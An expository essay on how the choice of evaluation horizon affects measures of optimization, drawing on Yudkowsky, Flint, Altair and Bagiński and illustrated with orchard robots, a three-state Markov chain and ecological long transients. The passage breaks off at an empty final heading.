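# Over What Timescale Should Optimization Be Measured?

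## What it means to say that a system optimizes

Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of theoretical AI safety that studies what agents and goals are, use "optimization" to mean steering the future towards some outcomes rather than others. They apply the word to chess programs, farmers who repair tractors, growing trees and biological evolution, as well as to the numerical routines it usually means in computer science. *Optimization*, a wiki page from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, summarizes it as moving the future into a smaller region of all the states it might have reached.

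Any claim that a system optimizes covers some period of time, and whether the claim is true can depend on the period. Imagine a company that sells below cost for three years to win customers, dominates its market by year ten, and collapses in year forty when a new technology makes its product worthless. An observer who judges the company by its value would call it incompetent after three years and formidable after ten, and would find no value left after forty. These judgments differ because each uses a different evaluation horizon, written T, which is the time at which, or up to which, an observer scores what a system has brought about.

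### Scoring an outcome against chance

Much of the later work starts from one of two definitions. The older comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI. In *Optimization* (2008), he pointed out that almost none of the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla would give a working vehicle, let alone one as good. So one can measure how strongly something has optimized by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it produced; the smaller the share, the stronger the optimization. He stated the measure more fully six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

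The measure needs two inputs. One is a state ordering, a ranking of the possible states of the world from worse to better by some criterion. Yudkowsky called it a preference ordering, but Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, drops the word "preference", because no mind has to hold the ranking. For a space probe rolling into a crater, lower simply ranks higher. The other input is a reference distribution: the probabilities that outcomes would have without the optimization being measured. If the system ends up in state s, then

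p = the total reference probability of all states that rank at least as high as s

bits of optimization = log2(1/p)

Suppose 1,024 outcomes are possible and equally likely by default. If a system reaches the fourth-best, four of the 1,024 outcomes are at least that good, so p is 1/256 and the score is 8 bits. Reaching the best outcome would score 10 bits. Each additional bit halves p, which is about one in a million at 20 bits.

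Suppose the company has those same 1,024 possible outcomes, ranked by the firm's value, and the reference distribution describes what would happen if its managers decided at random. At the end of year three, 768 outcomes are at least as good as the actual one, so p is 0.75 and the score is about 0.4 bits, below the 1 bit that a middling result would score. At the end of year ten, the company's outcome ranks fourth from the top and scores 8 bits. In year forty, it ranks last and scores 0. The formula doesn't specify a date, so its user must choose when to measure the company's state.

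Altair's version gives the company no credit in year three for the market its losses were buying, though one might argue that it was already doing well. He calls a state's degree of optimization a "timeless, static feature" that doesn't depend on what the state may lead to later. His example is a rocket meant to bring samples home from another planet. Samples sitting in the rocket before launch rank no higher than samples that blew up on the way, because in neither case are they on Earth. One can compute the expected value of what a state will lead to, but only after ranking the later states and choosing how much later to look.

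The reference distribution involves a choice too. For the rocket, Altair considers treating every place in the space around both planets as equally likely, or only the outcomes that release as much energy as the fuel holds, or only orbits that pass through the launch site. The more the observer assumes at the start, the less surprising a safe landing becomes and the fewer bits it earns. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reads the default as the observer's beliefs about what happens if the agent does nothing, or takes some default action. (Those beliefs may themselves change with the date.)

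Yudkowsky's chess examples make the choice of T easy to overlook. He points out that someone who plays against the chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves, and he takes this as a reason to describe it as optimizing. But the rules of chess determine when the game ends and the result can be judged. An observer who counted pieces halfway through might do so just after a strong player had made a sacrifice, and wrongly conclude that the player was losing. Most of the systems that people want to assess, such as companies, have no fixed endpoint. Bagiński (2024), in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, calls the end time "a free parameter, a choice that needs to be made".

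A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised another difficulty. If any optimizer in a given situation would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. This seems right, and it matters particularly for early measurements. The company's 0.4 bits in year three are evidence against its strategy only if good strategies would have produced results by then.

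Optimization can also be measured by its speed. Yudkowsky's "optimization power" is a total number of bits, regardless of how long the optimization took. Dovetail reserves "power" for optimization per unit of time, as physicists do for energy per unit of time, and lists duration as a separate measure of strength. If the reference distribution stayed the same, the company gained about 7.6 bits in the seven years after year three, so its average power in Dovetail's sense was a little over one bit a year.

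### Moving to a target despite disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization in terms of robustness, where Yudkowsky uses improbability. Under this definition, an optimizing system tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to the system as a whole and does not require separating an optimizer from the thing it optimizes. For example, a house-building crew sealed in a chamber with its materials is one optimizing system. If someone removes a wall at night, the crew puts it back in the morning.

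Flint's simplest case is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly steps downhill on a function whose lowest point among positive numbers is the right answer. If someone changes the current guess to 3 while the program is running, it still prints the same result. Billiard balls on a table also come to rest, but nudging one changes where they all stop, so Flint does not count them as an optimizing system. He also excludes Daniel Filan's example of a capped bottle. The cap keeps the water in the small region where it started, but a molecule placed outside would not return, so the basin is no larger than the target.

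Yudkowsky's definition can be applied at a single moment, but Flint's requires a period long enough for the system to reach its target, recover from disturbances, and stay there long enough for the arrival to count. Flint's program moves slowly. Starting from 1.0, its guess is about 1.04 after ten steps, or about 2.65 if someone changes it to 3 after the fifth step. Comparing the two runs at that point would reveal no common target, though a thousand steps later both guesses are about 1.41421. Similarly, a tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk and grow back to full size, which Flint takes as a sign of great robustness, but after a week there is only a stump. The period can't be too long either, because all such systems eventually decay. Flint concedes this, and one of his proposed repairs is to add "up to time T" to the definition.

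When a rival halves its prices, the company loses a third of its customers. Whether the company then "returns to its course" also depends on whether the observer waits one quarter or three years.

The two approaches do not always count the same systems as optimizers. A ball in a valley satisfies Flint's definition, though only weakly. Yudkowsky's May 2026 rewrite of *Optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, treats a ball on a mountain as less of an optimizer than the chess program Stockfish. One can predict the ball's motion better from the slope under it than by assuming it is heading for the bottom, and it may well get stuck in a pit. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts such simple cases as optimizers but regards agents as the more interesting class. It also states that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted. Any principle for choosing T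 therefore has to work with several definitions or be stated for a particular one.

### Three different horizons

A system's "horizon" can mean any of three periods. The planning horizon is how far ahead the system itself looks when it chooses what to do. A football manager who picks the team with the next three matches in mind has a planning horizon of three matches. The selection horizon is the period over which a process scores the things it selects. If the club's board keeps or dismisses managers based on a season's results, the selection horizon is one season. The evaluation horizon is the period over which an observer judges the system's effects. A historian who asks what the manager had done for the club ten years on is using an evaluation horizon of ten years.

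These need not match. After enough dismissals, the job will tend to go to managers whose methods produce results within a season, even if none of them plans beyond the next match. Such managers might neglect the youth team, and the historian would then judge them more harshly than the board would.

Agents differ in their planning horizons, or how far ahead they plan. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a dog, which turns around when called to get a reward soon but plausibly does nothing for a reward months away, whereas people work now for a holiday next year. The textbook calls an agent that looks only one step ahead myopic. Other agents plan for a fixed number of steps, or for as many as it takes to reach a destination. Some plan to go on forever, like the part of a legged robot that keeps it from falling over.

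An agent may act differently if it plans over a shorter horizon than its owner cares about. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that have to survive on a limited budget. They can favour gambles when the horizon is short, and become risk-neutral or risk-averse as it lengthens. An agent that optimizes for only the next few steps would be a poor choice for someone who wants the budget to last.

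A selection horizon belongs to the process that does the selecting. In machine learning, the designer can set it directly. *MONA* (2025), for example, describes training that gives no weight to rewards beyond a set number of steps. Evolution has its own periods, and Flint's tree shows why they should be distinguished from the organism's. Natural selection may explain the origin of a seed that grows into a tree, but it does not drive this tree's growth over the coming decades.

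### A fact about the system or a choice by the observer

Two of the three horizons are matters of fact, though an outsider may struggle to discover them. A programmer can look up how many moves ahead a chess program searches, and the club's board knows how long it gives a manager. It is less clear whether the evaluation horizon, T, is a fact about the system or a choice made by whoever is measuring.

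Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give some support to the second answer. They argue that any measurement of agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, holds only relative to a frame of prior commitments. They list four:

- where the boundary of the system runs
- which causal variables to use
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal
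- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

The same reasoning extends to a time window, although it is not on the list. For example, a thermostat may appear to adapt to the weather if we watch it for a whole winter, but not if we watch it for one still evening.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a similar point based on the vagueness of goals. A mouse heading for some cheese may want to eat it now, or to claim it now and eat it later, and it is unclear whether wanting cheese tomorrow still counts as wanting cheese. Winning a tennis match and winning it in under a given number of minutes are different goals, but a quick win fits both. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, "become profitable" and "become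 profitable by year ten" are different goals, and the company's behaviour may not reveal which it had.

Neither argument shows that every T is as good as any other. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible and mention predictive power as a candidate. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 2008, in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had commented that without a narrow enough prior on possible preferences, one might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences. Yudkowsky answered that most things we find it useful to call optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than our repeated observations of them take. A system can meet or fail this condition. For example, a goal that predicts a company's decisions year after year is better supported than one fitted to a single quarter.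 Trees also take a certain time to mature, and programs to converge, regardless of who is watching, and measuring either well before then reveals little about where it is heading. It remains disputed whether facts like these settle T or only rule out some bad choices.

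## Measuring steering at a chosen moment

The simplest way to handle T is to fix a date in advance and score the state of the world on that date. In *Draft*, Altair, who leads Dovetail, defines two measures that one can use this way. The first, absolute optimization, Ω(x), is the count of bits from the previous section, applied to a single state x.

Suppose someone wants as many heads as possible from three coins. There are eight equally likely results, and those with the same number of heads rank equally. Only one result in eight has three heads, so three heads scores 3 bits. Half of the results have at least two heads, so two heads scores 1 bit. One head scores about 0.2 bits, and no heads scores 0. Each extra head moves the coins up one rank, but the third head adds 2 bits while the first adds only about 0.2.

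Absolute optimization doesn't depend on how the state came about. Three coins that already lie heads up on a table score 3 bits even if nobody has touched them. Altair therefore adds relative optimization, which is the difference between two states on the same trajectory:

Ω(y|x) = Ω(y) − Ω(x)

Here x is the starting state and y is a later one. The score is 0 if the system stays where it is, positive if it moves up the ordering, and negative if it moves down. Altair expects this relative measure to be more useful than the absolute one. A state picked at random has an even chance of ranking in the top half, so in a sense the default level of absolute optimization is one bit, which he finds slightly awkward. He compares optimization to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points.

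Relative optimization adds up over successive periods, so the total depends only on where the system starts and ends. A system that climbs 3 bits and then slips back 3 scores 0, the same as a system that never moved. As Altair points out, the formula has no term for the time between x and y, so the observer has to supply it.

Bagiński came across the same gap in 2024, while working on a project that Altair led at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams do research together. He wanted to define the best optimizer in a set of agents, any of which could be put in charge of the same environment. The world changes from step to step by a fixed rule, and the best agent is the one whose environment ranks highest after a given number of steps:

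best agent = the agent A that maximizes the rank of (the environment after t_end steps with A in charge)

Bagiński's t_end is the same as T. He ranks only the states of the environment, so that an agent can't score well by altering its own internal state. If the task has a fixed last step, that step is an obvious choice for t_end. For tasks without one, he found several candidates, none clearly the best.

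### Two orchards

Much can depend on the choice, as a small example shows. Two robots look after identical orchards. Each orchard has 1,024 possible states, all equally likely under the reference distribution. An observer ranks the states by how much ripe fruit is on the trees. Both orchards start with a middling crop, worth 1 bit.

One robot, the spender, uses a fertilizer that gives a quick crop but exhausts the soil. The other, the saver, prunes its trees so hard that they bear nothing for a while and then bear heavily. By step 10,000, both robots have long since broken down, and both orchards are back to a middling crop.

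| | Start | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spender: rank from the top | 512 | 64 | 512 | 512 |
| Spender: absolute optimization (bits) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Spender: relative to the start (bits) | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Saver: rank from the top | 512 | 1,024 | 4 | 512 |
| Saver: absolute optimization (bits) | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Saver: relative to the start (bits) | 0 | −1 | +7 | 0 |

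At step 10, the spender has gained 3 bits and the saver has the worst possible crop. At step 100, the saver has gained 7 bits and the spender no longer benefits from its fertilizer. An observer who looked only at step 10,000 would conclude that neither robot had optimized anything.

The ordering alone shows which robot is ahead on each date, because both orchards started in the same state. It wouldn't be enough if the saver had started with a poorer crop and the observer wanted to know which robot had achieved more. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, explains that comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize typically takes extra structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function (which gives each state a number for how good it is). The page treats a single trajectory as the easy case, since one can see whether it is going up the ordering. That is true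 between any two dates, but the saver's trajectory goes down, then up, then down again, so the answer depends on which dates are compared.

The zeros at step 10,000 also depend on keeping the reference distribution fixed, but Altair allows it to change from one step to the next. Suppose that untended orchards usually turn to scrub, so that by step 10,000 only one in 64 would still have a middling crop or better. A middling crop then scores 6 bits, and each robot appears to have gained 5 bits by finishing where it started. Altair warns that his rules for relative optimization, including the rule that standing still scores 0, assume the same distribution throughout. Whether the robots should be credited with those 5 bits depends on what would have happened without them, which his separate measure of counterfactual optimization is meant to address.

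### Bits per step

Optimization power, in the sense of bits per unit of time, is relative optimization divided by T. One might hope that this division removes the dependence on T.

Over the first 10 steps, the spender's power is 0.3 bits per step and the saver's is −0.1. Over the first 100 steps, the spender's is 0 and the saver's is 0.07. Over 10,000 steps, both are 0. So the result still depends on T. An observer could try to avoid choosing T by comparing each robot's highest rate of the three, which would put the spender well ahead, 0.3 to 0.07. But comparing each robot's highest total gain would put the saver ahead, 7 bits to 3.

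The rate is also biased towards short periods. The scale stops at 10 bits, so an orchard that starts at 1 bit can gain at most 9. To match the spender's 0.3 bits per step, a robot would have to make the full 9-bit gain within 30 steps. A method that took 31 steps to produce the best possible crop would have a lower rate than a fertilizer that wears off.

The rate is still a sensible way to compare the speed of two programs that reach the same answer and stay there. But calculating it requires a length of time to divide by, and *Order-theoretic optimization* treats time as just another ordering, in which all that matters about two moments is which came first.

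### Combining several dates

Another option is to take readings on several dates and combine them. Bagiński points out that there are few ways to do this if states can only be ranked. One can pick the best state on the trajectory, the worst, the median or another quantile.

Applied to the three later readings in the table, these rules disagree:

- The maximum favours the saver, 8 bits to 4.
- The minimum favours the spender, 1 bit to 0.
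- The median is a tie, at 1 bit each.

Bagiński suggests that choosing a quantile means choosing what kind of agent to look for. A high quantile favours agents that hit a peak once, even briefly, while a low one favours agents that keep the state from getting too bad. He finds the minimum unsatisfying as a general rule because it selects whichever agent lets the state degrade least. That might suit someone choosing a robot to run a hospital's electricity supply, but it would be a poor way to choose a research laboratory.

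The quantile rules also depend on the choice of dates. The tie came from taking only three readings. If the saver's trees bear heavily for most of the 10,000 steps, a reading at every step would give the saver a median of 8 bits.

An ordering alone doesn't allow averaging, the obvious alternative, because it ranks the fourth-best crop above the sixty-fourth without specifying by how much. If the states are numbered from 0 for the worst to 1,023 for the best, the spender has the higher average, about 661 to the saver's 511. If the bits are averaged instead, the saver wins by 3 to 2. Both sets of numbers fit the same ordering. Bagiński calls the first numbering an "unjustified hack", comparable to assuming that all possibilities are equally likely when one has no idea how likely they are.

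The bits are better grounded, because they come from the reference distribution. An observer can average them, or sum them with less weight on later steps. But Bagiński notes that the problem then becomes one of maximizing a total reward, which makes him doubt how useful it was to start from an ordering alone. Averaging bits also treats rarity as if it were value, because bits measure how rare it is to do at least this well. A crop that scores 8 bits is much rarer than one that scores 4, but it might contain only a little more fruit.

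Even with a single fixed T, comparing optimizers can still require numbers when outcomes are uncertain. In Bagiński's example, one agent reaches the best state half the time and the third-best the other half. A second agent reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1% of the time. The ordering of states alone isn't enough to determine which is the better optimizer. Scored in bits over 1,024 equally likely states, the first agent averages about 9.2 and the second about 9.0. But if the top two states were worth 10 and 9 and the rest nothing, the first would average 5 and the second 8.9.

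### Steady improvement, episodes and convergence

Bagiński also tries defining optimization by the direction in which a system's states change. The strictest version requires every state to rank at least as high as the one before. This needs only an ordering of states, and it matches the intuition that an optimizing system makes things better over time. But as he points out, it excludes any system that accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, including many that people most want to call optimizers. The saver fails as soon as it starts pruning. The spender might pass for the first 10 steps, but it fails by step 100, when its crop has fallen from 4 bits to 1. So even this rule can give different answers for different periods.

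A less strict version divides the trajectory into episodes and checks whether each one is at least as good as the last. The observer then has to choose the episode length and how to score the states within each episode. If each episode is scored by its final state, the spender scores higher in the first episode when episodes last 10 steps, but the saver does when they last 100. Bagiński concludes that this returns him to his original problem.

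If a system settles down, the observer can wait until it does and then score it. This works well for Flint's program that computes the square root of two. Once its guess has stopped changing in the fifth decimal place, it hardly matters whether the observer reads it then or a million steps later. The orchards are harder to score this way. Suppose the observer stops once the crop has stayed the same for 20 steps. If the saver's trees are bare from step 5 to step 30, the observer stops at step 25 and records 0 bits. If the rule instead requires 1,000 unchanged steps, and the heavy crops last at least that long, the saver gets 8 bits. Bagiński lists the test of convergence as another free parameter, and here it determines the score, as T did before.

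### Whether only the last state counts

Altair replied to Bagiński that he never combines readings across a trajectory, because the goodness of the later states "totally screens off" the goodness of the earlier ones. He means that once we know how good the later states are, the earlier ones add nothing to the assessment.

This seems right for Altair's rocket. Once the samples are safely on Earth, the months they spent elsewhere shouldn't lower the mission's score. For cases where the past does seem to matter, Altair answers that if an agent values knowing or remembering that something happened, the memory is part of its present state of mind. A state covers the whole system, so the ordering can rank states with that memory above states without it.

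It works less well for things like heating. Suppose a householder runs an old boiler by hand to keep the house warm in winter. By July the house may be in the same state whether or not it was warm in January. The householder will remember a cold January, but in Bagiński's set-up the householder is the agent and the ranking covers only the environment, so that memory doesn't count, and some losses leave no memory in anyone. Altair acknowledged that separating the agent from the environment weakens his intuition.

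One could fix this by adding a record to the environment, such as a meter that counts warm days, and ranking the final states by the meter. The final state would then contain all the information needed. But someone still has to choose whether the meter records the number of warm days, the lowest temperature, or a running average. These are the same rules for combining dates, now built into the definition of the state.

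Even where Altair's reply holds, it doesn't determine T. The state at step 100 screens off the state at step 10, and the state at step 10,000 screens off both. Applied to later and later states, the principle eventually makes the two robots equal, which doesn't help someone who wanted fruit while the robots were working. The reply is best read as an argument for considering only the state at T, once T has been chosen, and leaving out earlier states.

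Bagiński ends by asking when an ordering of states can be turned into an ordering of whole trajectories without giving the states numerical values, an open problem he credits to Altair. The answer is easy when one trajectory ranks at least as high as another at every step. The first is then at least as good for any T, whether the observer takes the maximum, the minimum or the median. The orchards' curves cross, so they don't meet this condition. If two systems start level, the choice of T can reverse their comparison only if their curves cross, so it is worth plotting the curves before arguing about which T to use.

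### The shape of the curve

Altair thinks measuring optimization over the whole trajectory could be instructive, and he sketches three curves that all show strong relative optimization by the end of the period.

The first rises exponentially. Altair thinks this pattern is extremely common and suspects there are theorems to be found about which systems produce it. The exponential rise can't last in a world with a limited number of states. If an orchard started at 1 bit and doubled its bits every 10 steps, it would reach 8 bits at step 30 and the 10-bit ceiling before step 40. An observer with a T of 30 would see exponential growth, while one with a T of 300 would see a short climb followed by a long flat stretch.

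The second curve gets worse for a while, then recovers and overtakes the first. Altair compares this pattern to investing and to the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones. The saver's first 100 steps have this shape.

The third curve looks unimpressive for a long time and then shoots up. Altair likens it to a "fast takeoff", a term in AI discussions for a very rapid rise in a system's capabilities. He suggests that an agent could produce such a curve by spending a long time learning and gathering resources, then using them as quickly as possible. An early T is most misleading for this shape because the system may look as though it is doing nothing, whereas the spender's crop really is good at step 10.

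Average power depends only on the first state, the last state and the time between them, so it can't distinguish these three shapes if the curves start and end together. Machine learning researchers already plot the full curve of a model's loss, a measure of its error, throughout training. Altair counts these plots as examples of optimization trajectories.

He also suggests that a dip followed by a rise could be a sign that the system contains an agent. An agent may deliberately accept worse states because it understands that it must go through them to reach better ones, whereas a system that only ever takes the best next step would not.

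A dip is fairly weak evidence, though. A ball rolling quickly across a valley may climb a ridge and drop into a deeper valley on the other side. If lower positions count as better, as they do for Altair's probes in a crater, the ball's curve gets worse and then better without any planning. Many agents, such as a person walking up a flight of stairs, also reach their goals without a dip. And a dip looks like an investment only after the curve recovers. At step 10, the saver's curve looks the same as that of a robot that has ruined its trees by mistake.

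A more informative test would be to change the later payoff and see whether the dip goes away. Suppose the owner plans to cut down both orchards at step 50 and includes the date in the robots' instructions. If the saver prunes because it expects heavy crops around step 100, it should now leave its trees alone. If it prunes them anyway, the pruning was probably a fixed routine, and any foresight it reflects is the programmer's.

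## Systems that reach a target and later lose it

Both orchard robots had broken down by step 10,000, and every physical machine or organism eventually breaks down too. This is a problem for definitions based on the long run. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint equates his target set with what mathematicians call an attractor, a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays in. But if the house-building crew stays sealed in its chamber for long enough, the power runs out, the crew and the house decompose, and a uniform gas fills the chamber. Flint accepts that "in this sense there are no optimizing systems at all".

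He doesn't consider this a very serious challenge. Physicists and computer scientists routinely study steady states, and people describe thermostats without mentioning that the house will eventually cease to exist. He still offers two fixes. One is to assume that power comes from outside the system and judge the system on that condition. The other is to count a system as optimizing if, up to a finite time T, it tends towards its target set.

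An outside power source doesn't keep a system at its target forever. A fridge plugged into the mains never runs short of electricity, but its compressor still wears out. A forest lasts longer because it uses sunlight to replace its dead trees, but the sun will eventually die too. Measuring over a finite time T handles every kind of failure, but the observer has to choose T.

### Why the narrowing can't last

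A system is ergodic if, over a long enough time, the share of time it spends in each part of its state space doesn't depend on where it started. For example, a gas molecule in a sealed box ends up spending about a thousandth of its time in any given thousandth of the box, so in the long run no small region stands out as a target. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail says that optimization is in some sense impossible in ergodic systems, because every trajectory eventually spreads out. Yet the laws of physics are often ergodic, and people regularly see what looks like optimization. Dovetail reconciles the two by proposing that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory.

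An isolated system faces a related limit if its laws are reversible, meaning that each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor. A thousand different starting states then lead to a thousand different states at every later time, so the system can't bring all of its possible states into a smaller set.

A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley because friction passes its energy to the surroundings. Suppose the ball has four possible positions and the air around it has four possible states, which makes 16 combinations. If the air starts in one particular state, all four positions can lead to the bottom, but each must leave the air in a different state. The number of possible positions falls from four to one, while the number of possible air states rises from one to four. Repeating this would require fresh air in the original state.

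The builders also turn food and fuel into waste heat. At the level of individual molecules, the warm chamber with a finished house must have at least as many possible arrangements as the chamber had at the start. So Flint's target set can be small only in terms of features that an observer picks out, such as where the bricks are. The builders can keep the bricks in order only while they have somewhere to put the disorder they produce.

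### A chain with three states

A system that eventually loses its target can still look very stable. For example, suppose a system has three states: outside, target and decayed. It starts outside. At each step, it moves from outside to target with probability 0.1, and from target to decayed with probability 0.0001. Once decayed, it stays that way. On average, it takes 10 steps to reach the target and then stays there for 10,000.

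To be in the target at step n, the system must have arrived at some step k and not decayed since. The chance of arriving at exactly step k is 0.9^(k−1) × 0.1, and the chance of surviving the remaining steps is 0.9999^(n−k). Multiplying these and adding up over every k from 1 to n gives a geometric series, which sums to

P(in target at step n) = 0.1 × (0.9999^n − 0.9^n) / (0.9999 − 0.9)

Since 0.1 divided by 0.0999 is almost exactly 1, this is roughly the chance that a system that starts in the target would stay there for n steps, minus the chance that a system that starts outside would still be outside after n steps.

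| Step | Outside | In target | Decayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.99 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 0.00005 | almost 1 |

On a logarithmic time axis, the chance of being in the target rises around step 10, levels off, and falls around step 10,000. It stays above 0.9 from step 22 to step 1,063 and peaks at 0.993 at step 66. Measurements at steps 100 and 1,000 therefore give similar results, which makes it tempting to set T within this range. A system knocked out of the target during this period takes 10 steps on average to return.

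The chain's only attractor is the decayed state, so a definition based purely on the long run would make decay the target. Flint's size condition prevents this in physical cases. He says the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one, because disordered states make up nearly all of its possible states, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin. The chain represents decay as a single state, but that state stands for a vast number of arrangements of matter.

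The plateau exists because arrival is much faster than decay. If the chance of decay were 0.05 a step, the chance of being in the target would peak at only 0.52, at step 13, and fall below 0.2 by step 45. Whatever T we chose, the system would not appear to hold its target reliably. This may be why Flint's thermostat seems unproblematic. It warms a room within an hour and lasts for years, so almost any sensible T gives the same result.

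### Settling quickly and leaving slowly

Mathematicians call this pattern metastability. *Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (2016) describes a region as metastable, roughly, if a system settles down inside it much faster than it leaves. *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (2012) compares the two times using the quasi-stationary distribution, the spread of states that a system settles into if it stays in the region long enough. The system typically takes a time of 1/(λ2 − λ1) to reach this distribution, where λ1 is the rate of leaving and λ2 is the next-slowest rate in the region.

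That theory concerns continuous motion, but a close counterpart applies to the chain. If we treat "outside" and "target" together as the region, and decay as leaving it, then λ1 is 0.0001 and λ2 is 0.1, so the system settles in about 10 steps and leaves the region after about 10,000.

Once a system has settled, the time until it leaves follows an exponential distribution, so the expected remaining time doesn't depend on how long the system has already stayed. A chain that has held its target for 9,000 steps will stay another 10,000 on average, the same as one that has just arrived. A long record of success helps an observer estimate the failure rate, but doesn't show whether a failure is near. The chain therefore models sudden accidents better than gradual wear. An old compressor is more likely to fail this year than a new one, so a plateau for fridges would end more abruptly.

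T can also affect which target an observer identifies. *Metastable behavior in Markov processes with internal states* (2013) analyses processes with two stable points. On intermediate timescales, such a process settles around the nearer one as if the other did not exist. An observer who watched for that long would report a single target, and would have to watch for much longer to see the process move back and forth between the two.

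These calculations need a region with a boundary. *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains* (2024) points out that studying exits is useful only when the metastable state corresponds to a confined part of the state space, and looks for a substitute for other cases. It is much harder to say on what day a company stopped being well run than when a fridge stopped working.

### Long transients in ecosystems

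Ecologists have documented real systems that stay in one pattern for a long time and then leave it. Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2018), in *Transient phenomena in ecology*, call such a pattern a long transient if it meets two conditions. The system approaches the pattern fairly quickly and stays for a long time, though not permanently, and the eventual switch to another pattern takes much less time than the stay. They list cases of very different lengths, including these:

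| System | What changed | Years | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour beetles in a laboratory | Nearly constant numbers gave way to large swings | about 1.5 | 15 |
| Fish on Canada's Scotian Shelf | Bottom-dwelling fish replaced small forage fish as the dominant group | 20 | 5–8 |
| Voles in Europe | Numbers switched between cyclic and non-cyclic patterns, or between cycles of different lengths | about 30 | 60 |
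| Dungeness crabs | Large swings died down to an equilibrium | 45 | 10–15 |

A five-year study would last more than three times as long as the beetles' transient but cover only one or two crab generations. The two transients are about equally long when counted in generations.

These patterns aren't necessarily good for anyone, and they would meet Flint's definition only if the system tended to return to them after a disturbance. Still, some of the mathematics is close to his. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) includes a version of its theory in which a system must be able to enter the slow pattern from outside. Flint's capped bottle would not meet this requirement, and it doesn't meet Flint's definition either.

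One cause of long transients is a "ghost attractor", the remains of an attractor that no longer exists. Hastings and colleagues describe a ball resting in a well on an uneven surface. If the surface slowly deforms until the well disappears, the ball starts to roll away, but it may take a very long time to leave because the ground there is still nearly flat. The standard equation is dx/dt = r + x², which has a stable resting point when r is slightly negative and none when r is slightly positive. In the second case, x still moves very slowly near zero, and the whole passage takes about π/√r units of time, which is 31 units if r is 0.01 and 314 if r is 0.0001. A system can therefore stay near a state for an arbitrarily long time without having an attractor there.

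In *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, Koch (2026) studies ghosts, which are regions where a system lingers before moving on. Ghosts can link into channels and cycles, so that the system lingers at one after another. Someone who observed the system only while it lingered at the first ghost would probably mistake that for its final state.

Telling a transient from a permanent state is also hard in practice. *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems* (Francis, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) discusses an experiment at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, where several years of added nitrogen allowed two European grass species to displace a diverse mix of native ones. The European grasses remained dominant for decades after the nitrogen stopped, even once the soil had returned to its original state. Decades of data fit two explanations.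 The meadow may be in a new stable state, in which case the native plants won't recover without help, or it may be moving slowly past an unstable equilibrium, in which case they will eventually return by themselves.

The same difficulty arises in lakes on a shorter timescale. Francis and colleagues cite a review of eight European and American lakes in which cutting phosphorus pollution worked in every lake but took 5 to 30 years. An official who checked the slowest lake after ten years might well have concluded that the policy had failed.

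*A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (2025) adds that when ecologists call a state transient, they usually mean that nobody has yet found a steady state or cycle that explains it, though one may exist. The label can therefore reflect how much ecologists know as well as how the system behaves.

Long-run analysis can still be a good guide to shorter timescales. *Impulsive Fire Disturbance in a Savanna Model* compares a model savanna's state after about 30 years with its eventual state, which is easier to compute. The two barely differ for most of the settings tested. The exceptions lie near the thresholds at which the model's long-run behaviour shifts, where the savanna changes more slowly.

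### How long the result has to last

*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished online note, puts the required duration into the definition itself. It starts with a set of constraints placed on a system, such as the shape someone has carved into a rock. Three further ingredients are needed:

- f(C), the set of states compatible with the constraints C
- τ, a rule that gives every state the system might move to in one step
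- Φ, a score for how well optimized a state is

The constraints are (t,p)-robust if

the lowest value of Φ over τ^t(f(C)) ≥ p

The condition holds if, from every state the constraints allow, every possible development leads after t steps to a result that scores at least p.

The note's idea is that optimizing something normally includes making sure it stays that way. Someone who carves a rock doesn't want it to dissolve 100 milliseconds after they finish. The note then considers a person who needs the rock to stay optimized for only 100 milliseconds, and answers that the person's policy for carving it still has to be robust for longer. For example, a sculptor might need a figure to last only for one camera flash, but may still have to cope with a week of slipped chisels and bad light while making it. The finished object and the process that produces it can therefore need different time horizons.

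The formula has two weaknesses. It checks the state only at step t, although the note describes it as keeping the system in the target region for at least that long. A system that left the target and returned by step t would pass. The formula also considers only the worst case. The three-state chain fails it after a single step in the target because it has a one in 10,000 chance of decaying. The note mentions adding probabilities as a possible extension. If the chain started in the target and needed only a 90% chance of staying there, it would pass for any t up to 1,053 steps.

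### Reaching a target once or keeping it

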